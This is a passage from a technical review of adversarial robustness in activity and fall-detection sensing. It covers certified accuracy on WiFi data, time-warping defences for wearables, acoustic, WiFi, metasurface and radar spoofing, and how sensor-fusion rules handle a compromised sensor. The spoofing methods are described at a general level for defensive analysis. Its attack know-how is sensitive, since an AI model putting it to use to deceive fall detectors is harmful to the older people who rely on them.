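Smoothed networks on NTU-Fi had a certified accuracy of 82.1%, but an accuracy of only 28.6% under the attack. The two figures are compatible because they refer to perturbations of very different sizes. The average certified radius was 0.59.

Comparing this radius with the attack requires the scale of the input. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes standardised each subcarrier, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. An NTU-Fi recording has 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 entries and therefore a norm of about √85,500, or 292. At 10 dB, the attack can have a norm of up to 92, more than 150 times the certified radius, which corresponds to about 54 dB. Even the weakest attack in the benchmark, at 40 dB, is five times larger than the radius and fooled undefended networks on NTU-Fi only 3% of the time, so the certificate covers only perturbations that posed little risk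 to these networks.

The scale of the data is somewhat uncertain because the published smoothing formula sets negative values to zero, which makes sense for raw amplitudes but not for standardised data, where about half the values are negative. The conclusion holds either way. The radius would match the attack only if a typical entry were about 0.006, and raw amplitudes averaging 20 units would make the gap between them 20 times wider.

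The certificate is so small because each recording has so many entries. At a fixed level in decibels, the norm of an attack grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the certified radius can't exceed a few times σ. With a cap of 2.75σ, certifying a 10 dB attack on an NTU-Fi recording would take noise with a standard deviation of about 34. The data's own standard deviation is 1, so no classifier could recognise anything through that much noise. The average radius was the same for all five networks to two decimal places, which suggests that most recordings had reached the cap.

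The 384 numbers from a wrist accelerometer are much easier to certify. The required σ would be about 0.7 at 20 dB and 0.07 at 40 dB. Designers could also compress the WiFi input before adding noise, but the guarantee would then apply to the compressed data, and they would have to work out what it means for the original signal.

### Wearables, radar and the choice of distance

Research on defences for wearables and other time series has concentrated on whether a norm is the right measure of distance between signals. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found that an adversarial example could be further from the original signal than two signals from different classes were from each other. Training a model to give the original label to every signal within that distance would teach it wrong labels, and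 they report that such training can reduce accuracy on real data.

TSA-STAT limits changes in statistical features of the signal, such as its mean and standard deviation. The attack passes the signal through a polynomial with optimised coefficients, which gives it more ways to change the signal within those limits than only adding a perturbation. TSA-STAT also provides a certificate in terms of these statistics, using random noise as in randomised smoothing. The certification either confirms that the label cannot change within a bound or gives no result.

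Statistics that ignore the order of samples can't separate all activities, though. If somebody stood up by exactly reversing the movement of sitting down, the accelerometer would record the same values in reverse order, and the mean, standard deviation and all other such statistics would be identical. A correct classifier must label the two recordings differently, so no guarantee can cover every signal with similar statistics. A guarantee must also limit how the signal may change.

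Timing causes the opposite problem for norms. If a spike of 10 m/s² arrives one sample late, the ℓ2 distance from the original is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 m/s², although nothing important has changed. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching each sample to the most similar nearby part of the other signal, so the distance in this example is zero. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, use a related measure that adds up all possible alignments π:

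D(x, x′) = −ν log Σ_π exp(−d_π(x, x′)/ν).

Here d_π is the total distance under one alignment, and ν determines how strongly the best alignments dominate. As ν approaches zero, D becomes the ordinary time-warping distance. Unlike that distance, D has a gradient everywhere, so it can replace the norm in adversarial training. Computing D exactly takes time proportional to the square of the window's length, so the training algorithm, RO-TS, samples a few alignments at each step and keeps a running average. Belkhouja and colleagues report that RO-TS produces more robust models than earlier training methods. The same laboratory's *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) also replaces Euclidean distance with time warping, to create attacks and to train against them.

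A time-warping distance has to suit the sensor. Someone who falls and someone who lies down slowly may move their joints along almost the same path at different speeds. Time warping largely ignores speed, so the distance between their skeleton sequences could be close to zero, and training with it would make a fall detector worse at telling the two apart. The problem is smaller for acceleration data because slower movements also produce smaller accelerations.

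There is little evidence on robust training for radar. Czerkawski and colleagues found that training on perturbed examples made micro-Doppler classifiers less vulnerable to attack, while Zhou and colleagues measured its effect only on ordinary disturbances. Certification would face the same obstacle as in WiFi. The radar array has 163,840 entries, nearly twice as many as an NTU-Fi recording, so smoothing each entry separately would produce an even smaller radius relative to the signal.

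### Norm guarantees and physical attacks

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same if the classifier's input changes by less than R in the chosen norm, whatever causes the change and whatever the attacker knows. This covers physical attacks that use sound, changed movements or radio signals, but only if they stay within R, and most of those in the earlier sections change the input by much more.

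If the coordinates are in metres, the skeleton certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not cover some of the slow, coarse changes that a performer could make. For example, holding one elbow 10 centimetres higher for 120 frames changes the input by at least 0.1 × √120, or about 1.1, which is more than twice the radius. The certificate does cover a shift of a few millimetres in every coordinate, but nobody could perform that shift.

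If a loudspeaker shifts a wearable's accelerometer readings by 0.1 g across all 384 samples, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 19 m/s². Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 m/s² would certify a radius of 2.3 m/s² if 99% of the noisy copies received the same label. Even the spike that arrived one sample late falls outside that radius, and a fabricated activity would fall outside any sensible radius.

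Processing between the sensor and the classifier can strengthen or weaken a guarantee. A filter that removes frequencies above 8 Hz makes a faster vibration harmless, however strong, provided it doesn't overload the sensor. Dividing a quiet channel by its small standard deviation enlarges any change to it. For fixed linear steps like these, a designer can convert a certified radius at the classifier into one at the sensor. This conversion doesn't work for a pose estimator, so a guarantee for joint coordinates doesn't cover changes to the clothing or video from which they were estimated.

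A more promising approach is to add the noise to the things an attacker can control. Suppose a WiFi classifier reads the logarithm of the amplitude. A dishonest sender who multiplies the LTF by a factor c then adds log c to the input, and a designer could smooth over log c instead of over each entry. With σ = 0.2 and 99% agreement, the radius is 0.47. The protection this gives depends on how many factors the attacker can set:

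| What the sender can choose | Number of factors | Certified increase, if equal for all |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for the whole recording | 1 | 59% |
| One for each subcarrier | 114 | 4.5% |
| One for each subcarrier and packet | 28,500 | 0.28% |

The calculation is optimistic, because 99% agreement is harder to reach when the noise varies in more ways. Still, the guarantee in the first row would be useful against a sender who can only change the overall power. The last row covers attacks like GRAW, which changed the channel by at least 40% on average.

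## Checks on the signal and the combination of several sensors

Most physical attacks change the input by far more than any certificate covers. Large changes are also easier to notice, so software can check each measurement first and reject those that look wrong.

Such a check must accept nearly all genuine data. A detector that reads a new four-second window every four seconds processes 21,600 windows a day, so a check that rejects 1% of genuine windows would discard 216 a day. Reducing that to one a day requires loosening the check, which also makes it easier for an attacker to pass.

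### Motion sensors

A watch can use its gyroscope to check its accelerometer. Software uses the measured rotation to work out which way gravity points, subtracts gravity from the acceleration and adds up the remainder over time to get a speed. This would expose the seated wearer's impossible speed of 2 m/s in the earlier example, but the check can't be very strict, because an error of one degree in the direction of gravity adds a false acceleration of 0.17 m/s², which produces a speed error of 0.7 m/s after four seconds.

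Changes that alternate in direction pass this check because they cancel out in the sum. A false acceleration of 0.1 g that swings back and forth twice a second, roughly the rhythm of walking, never produces a speed above 0.16 m/s. A swinging arm also turns, so software can look for a walking rhythm in the accelerometer data that has no matching rotation in the gyroscope data. This would detect a loudspeaker that disturbs only the accelerometer. The two sensors usually resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to affect both consistently. Malware that can edit both data streams could still make them match.

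A filter against sound must act before the sensor samples the signal, because sampling can make a fast tone look like a slow movement. A simple analogue low-pass filter with a 25 Hz cutoff would reduce a 5,000 Hz tone by a factor of about 200, so a false reading of 1 g would become 0.005 g. The filter would not stop an output control attack, in which the sound overloads the amplifier, because the false reading is already constant when it reaches the filter.

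Slightly irregular sampling also helps. One cycle of the tone lasts 0.2 milliseconds, so shifting each sample by a random fraction of a cycle hardly affects the record of a movement, but it turns the tone's false reading into random noise, which disrupts classifiers much less. Padding around the chip is a weaker defence, because if it cuts the sound pressure to a tenth, an attacker can compensate by moving the speaker from one metre away to ten centimetres.

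*WearGuard* (2025) repairs the signal instead of rejecting it. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it, reconstructs a clean version of the IMU data, and a second module keeps the classifier's internal features consistent over time. The system recovered over 85% of clean accuracy under four kinds of attack, so a classifier with 95% clean accuracy would reach about 81%. This is useful against perturbations that enter through the software path, but an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute gradients through it. The autoencoder would also probably reconstruct a fabricated walking signal as walking.

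### Skeletons

Bone-length and motion checks are meant to detect edits to joint coordinates made after pose estimation. They would catch careless edits, but several skeleton attacks already keep bone lengths and motion within the limits these checks enforce.

Measurement noise weakens the checks further. If each joint's position is off by about 1 centimetre along the bone, the measured length of a 25-centimetre forearm varies by about 1.4 centimetres, or 6%, without any attack. The attack by Zheng and colleagues changed bone lengths by only 1 to 3%. A stricter check would have rejected most of BASAR's results on NTU60, but probably also many unaltered Kinect recordings.

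A second camera provides a comparison that doesn't depend on anatomy. Suppose each camera locates an elbow to within about 2 centimetres. The two estimates then typically differ by about 3 centimetres, so moving the elbow by 10 centimetres in one camera's data would stand out, but moving it by 1 centimetre would not. Averaging over many frames would help detect smaller changes only if the errors varied from frame to frame, and a pose estimator often repeats the same error. The comparison also can't detect an attack in which a person physically performs the altered movement, because both cameras record it correctly.

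### WiFi

A malicious router that alters the LTF multiplies the channel estimates at all of the receiver's antennas by the same factor. A moving body affects the signal to each antenna along a different path, so it would rarely change all the estimates by the same factor. The receiver's automatic gain control can also scale all the estimates together, so the suspicious pattern is a factor that varies between subcarriers but is the same across antennas.

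Packets from a second device, such as a laptop, allow another comparison. A person crossing the room usually affects both the laptop's signal and the router's, while an altered LTF affects only the router's. These comparisons might expose attacks like GRAW, but existing security software may not make them. Huang and colleagues report that their ZigBee interference bypassed existing schemes for detecting malicious signals.

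Metasurfaces are harder to find. A passive surface transmits no signal of its own, so a search for an unauthorised transmitter won't reveal it. Chen and colleagues point out that a detector has to distinguish the surface's effect from ordinary fading, blocked paths, movement and hardware faults. The attacker may be detectable earlier, while the surface runs through thousands of patterns for calibration. But Kortz and colleagues note that random patterns resemble channel noise, and that the attacker can order the patterns so that the channel changes only gradually.

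Protecting the beamforming feedback makes calibration itself harder. Encryption would stop an attacker from reading in these reports how each pattern on the surface affects the channel. Randomised precoding is an alternative that scrambles the channel before the receiver measures it. If the transmitter multiplies its antenna signals by a secret matrix Q, the receiver measures

H′ = HQ,

and a trusted sensor that has the full measurement and knows Q can recover H = H′Q⁻¹. If Q changes with every packet, an eavesdropper sees the reports change even when the room is still. Either measure would also lock out a carer's sensor that relies on the open reports, unless it has the key.

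Kortz and colleagues proposed these protections but did not test them. They also suggested randomised beamforming to counter an attacker who builds a replica of the room. The channel in their own replica, which had the same devices and geometry, had a correlation of 0.73 with the victim's channel, compared with 0.96 between repeated measurements of the victim's channel. The attack still partly worked at 0.73, so randomisation would have to lower the correlation considerably.

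### Radar

Keeping a radar's chirp settings secret is not enough if they stay constant. *MadRadar* (2026) describes an attack that estimates an unknown car radar's configuration in real time and uses the estimate to deceive the radar. A radar that varies its chirps unpredictably is a harder target because the attacker's estimate goes out of date.

Suppose the radar's chirps have a slope of 61 MHz per microsecond and the attacker's have a slope of 60. The difference between the two frequencies then grows by 1 MHz every microsecond, or 50 MHz over a 50-microsecond chirp. A genuine echo has a constant beat frequency and appears at one distance, while the attacker's signal smears across many distances or falls outside the receiver's band.

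Varying the slope also helps against devices that send back the radar's own chirp with a shifted frequency. With a slope of S, a shift of δ changes the apparent distance by

Δd = cδ/2S.

A frequency shift of 0.8 MHz moves the false person by 2 metres at a chirp slope of 60 MHz per microsecond and by 4 metres at 30 MHz per microsecond. If the radar switches between the two slopes, the false person jumps by 2 metres while a real person stays in place. To prevent this jump, the device would have to measure each new slope and adjust its shift before the chirp ended.

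*Who Is in Control?* (2021) combines a related method, challenge-response authentication, with radio fingerprinting. In challenge-response authentication, a system sends a challenge and checks whether the reply fits. Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small irregularities in its hardware. In field experiments with a test car, attackers could add false obstacles and fake the positions of real ones. The paper reports that the two defences reliably detect such attacks.

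These methods work against a separate transmitter but not against a passive reflector, which returns every chirp the radar sends, whatever its slope. The metal plate that Bi and colleagues taped to people would get past these methods. So would Nallabolu and colleagues' device, which imitates breathing by changing only the phase of the returned chirp, provided it handles the radar's whole frequency range.

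Other detectors look for anomalies in the echoes themselves. Kortz and colleagues cite mmGuard, a 2026 countermeasure against physical attacks on millimetre-wave radar, as an example. They argue that anomaly detection makes attacks harder but can't stop an attacker whose signal fits what the sensor would normally record.

### When the false measurement is identical

That argument holds for any detector whose only input is the measurement, because such a detector, like a classifier, has to treat a real walk and an exact copy of it the same way.

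A radar with secret, varying chirps is harder to fool because it can check each echo against the chirp it sent. An attacker can't prepare one recording in advance, since the correct echo depends on a chirp the radar hasn't yet selected. A passive reflector still defeats this check because it reflects whatever chirp the radar sends.

Another option is to keep attackers from learning how their equipment affects the channel, as encrypted feedback does. Kortz and colleagues warn that such measures block only particular ways of learning this. Their attack that copies an object's reflection after one visit to the room doesn't need this knowledge. The copies of three objects had errors between −19.1 and −15.1 dB, while the two most similar objects differed by −11.2 dB. Each copy was therefore closer to its own object than to any other, but the experiment did not include people.

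A defender can also prevent the attacker from placing a surface near the sensor. This may be feasible in a locked factory hall, but it is harder in most homes, where carers, visitors and repair workers come and go. Adding measurements that the attacker can't control is often more practical, and a different kind of sensor seems the obvious way to get them. Han and colleagues list cross-checking different types of sensor among the defences for radio sensing.

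### What sensor fusion assumes

Sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors' data, certainly can improve accuracy. Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition*, compared seven methods on 61 hours of wrist movement, sound and humidity recorded by 20 people at home. The best scored 0.82 on a measure that averages performance over all activities, compared with 0.76 for the dataset's original method. Accuracy on ordinary recordings is a different matter from security, however. The argument that fusion makes a system secure has three premises:

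1. The sensors fail independently.
2. The attacker can't reach all of them.
3. The fusion rule doesn't follow the compromised sensor.

Independence between sensors matters even without an attacker. If a watch and a radar each miss 5% of falls independently, both miss only 0.25% of falls. But if 3% of all falls are slow slides from a chair that neither sensor can recognise, both miss at least 3%, twelve times as many. An attacker can exploit such shared weaknesses, for example by waiting until the person is in a place where the radar works badly.

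Whether an attacker can reach every sensor depends on the installation. A neighbour would need to disturb the watch with sound and the radar with radio, which is much harder than disturbing only one of them. Malware on a hub that receives both data streams could alter them together, and a jammer could cut off both sensors if they use the same WiFi. Different sensor types don't always require separate attacks. Kortz and colleagues cite experiments in which physical objects fooled systems that combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. In the home, He's fake WiFi signals were synchronised with spoofed video.

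The fusion rule is probably the easiest part to get wrong. A compromised sensor can outweigh a correct one if its output is more extreme. Suppose a person falls, and the system adds the log-odds of a fall from each sensor, starting from even odds. The radar gives a fall a probability of 95%, or log-odds of 2.9. An attacker lowers the watch's probability to 0.01%, or log-odds of −9.2. The total is −6.3, so the system puts the probability of a fall at 0.2%.

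Limiting each sensor's contribution to between −2 and 2 prevents this. With two sensors, the total is then zero, a tie. A third sensor that is not under attack and also detects the fall raises the total to 2 and the probability of a fall to 88%, so a cap works much better with three sensors than with two.

Gated fusion, the most accurate method in the comparison by Mohamady and colleagues, has no such built-in cap. It uses data from all the sensors to compute a weight for each one, so it can ignore a noisy microphone, for example. An attacker may be able to exploit this by altering the watch's signal so that the gate gives the watch more weight. A compromised sensor can mislead learned fusion, since Kurniawan and colleagues needed to alter only one of eight wearable sensors to produce the label they wanted.

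### Fused models under attack

The most detailed experiments on this question concern cars. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, combined a camera and lidar to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They scored the models by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises missed and false detections. On unaltered data, the fused models scored 0.35 to 0.36, the camera alone 0.32 and lidar alone 0.24. The fused models also withstood attacks on one sensor better than models that used only that sensor.

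Adversarial training mostly removed this advantage. Training a fused model on perturbed camera images often made it less robust to camera attacks and much less robust to lidar attacks. In the version that combined the two inputs at the start, this training lowered the score on unaltered data from 0.36 to 0.20. Training on perturbed lidar data usually made the model less robust to camera attacks too, though the effect was smaller. When Wang and colleagues perturbed both inputs during training, robustness improved only slightly.

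A simple model suggests why protecting one sensor can weaken another. Suppose the fused score is

s = a · s_watch + (1 − a) · s_radar,

with a = 0.5. Training against attacks on the watch may lower a to 0.2. An attack on the watch then has 60% less effect, but an attack on the radar has 60% more, because the radar's weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. This can't be the whole explanation, since camera training also made some models more vulnerable to camera attacks. Wang and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, so stronger training might give better results. Perturbing only the areas around cars, which is closer to what a physical attacker could do, already did less damage than perturbing the whole image.

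Certified fusion replaces such measurements with a proof. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, randomly select a few entries from each sensor's recording, classify them, repeat this 100 times and return the most common label. If an attacker has changed only a few entries, many of the selections contain none of them. Let e be the probability that a selection contains no altered entry, and let p_A and p_B again be the bounds on the shares of the top label and the runner-up. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the label can't change if

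p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − e).

The MMCert paper tested its method on emotion recognition from video and sound. Each selection the method drew from a recording contained 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. With 8 video frames and 8 audio frames altered, MMCert guaranteed correct labels for more than 40% of the recordings, while an older method that samples from both inputs as a single pool guaranteed none. With 10 of each altered, MMCert also guaranteed none.

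The sudden drop comes largely from the limited number of votes. Even if all 100 votes agree, the statistical bounds can establish a margin of only about 0.83. That is enough for 8 altered frames in each input, where e is about 0.61 and the required margin is 0.78, but not for 10, where e is 0.54 and the required margin is 0.93. More votes would help a little, but with these selections no number of votes could certify more than 11 altered frames in each input.

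This would be a weak guarantee for fall detection. A half-second fall fills about an eighth of a four-second window, or 16 of the watch's 128 samples and 5 of the radar's 40 frames. Certifying a label against an attacker who can alter that many entries, with the same 100 votes, would limit each selection to three entries in total, which is probably too few for any classifier to recognise a fall. If the attacker controls the whole watch, every selection that includes a watch sample contains an altered entry, so e is zero and there is no guarantee.

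Findings from cars and emotion recognition apply only partly to a watch combined with a radar. A camera and lidar in a car record the same scene from nearly the same place, whereas a watch measures one wrist and a radar measures the whole body. The errors of the watch and radar may be more independent, but the two will also disagree more often when there is no attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and similar systems, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

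### A watch reports a fall and the radar does not

Suppose an older person's watch reports a fall and the radar in the room reports none. The person may have fallen behind the sofa, or vigorous hand washing may have triggered a false alarm. An attacker may also have used sound to shake the watch's sensor, or hidden a real fall from the radar. The two labels alone can't distinguish these cases, so the system needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree.

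This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show the drawbacks of each rule. A person falls once in 100 days. The watch detects 95% of falls and raises two false alarms a day, the low end of what Yasmin and colleagues measured with retrained models. The radar detects 90% of falls and raises one false alarm a day. Over the 100 days, ten of the watch's false alarms coincide with false alarms from the radar. The sensors miss falls independently.

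| Rule for raising the alarm | Falls missed | False alarms in 100 days | Sensors to deceive to hide a fall | Sensors to deceive to fake a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch alone | 5% | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Radar alone | 10% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Either sensor | 0.5% | 290 | 2 | 1 |
| Both sensors | 14.5% | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Both, or one if the wearer doesn't answer a prompt | 0.5% | 24 | 2 | 1, if nobody answers |

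The last row assumes that the wearer answers 95% of unnecessary prompts and never dismisses a real fall.

When only the watch reports a fall, there are 190 false alarms for every 0.095 real falls, so about one such report in 2,000 is real. Calling for help each time makes sense only if a missed fall is at least 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a person who could lie on the floor all night. But many people would switch off a system that gave nearly three false alarms a day, and it would then miss all their falls.

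These figures change when someone attacks one of the sensors. If an attacker can reliably hide falls from the radar, the rule that requires both sensors to detect a fall misses every one, while the rule that accepts either sensor still catches 95%. If an attacker can trigger the watch with sound, they can cause as many false alarms as they like under the either-sensor rule, but hardly any under the rule that requires both.

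More generally, if a system has n sensors and raises the alarm when at least k of them report a fall, an attacker must deceive n − k + 1 sensors to hide a fall that all would otherwise detect, and k to fake one. These two numbers add up to n + 1. With two sensors, one of the numbers must be 1, so a simple vote can't protect against both attacks. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker must deceive two sensors in either case, provided one attack can't deceive two at once.

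With only a watch and a radar, asking the wearer is probably the best rule. It adds a short delay and 280 prompts in 100 days, but the system still calls for help if the wearer is unconscious and doesn't answer. Compared with requiring both sensors, it catches 0.14 more falls in 100 days but raises 14 more false alarms. Leaving aside the nuisance of the prompts, this is worthwhile if a missed fall is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

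The system should also distinguish between a radar detecting someone standing and a radar detecting nobody. If the radar covers only half of the places where the person might fall, the share of watch-only reports that are real rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 370. A radar recording of the person then walking around is much better evidence of a false alarm than a radar detecting nobody, unless an attacker has fabricated the walk.
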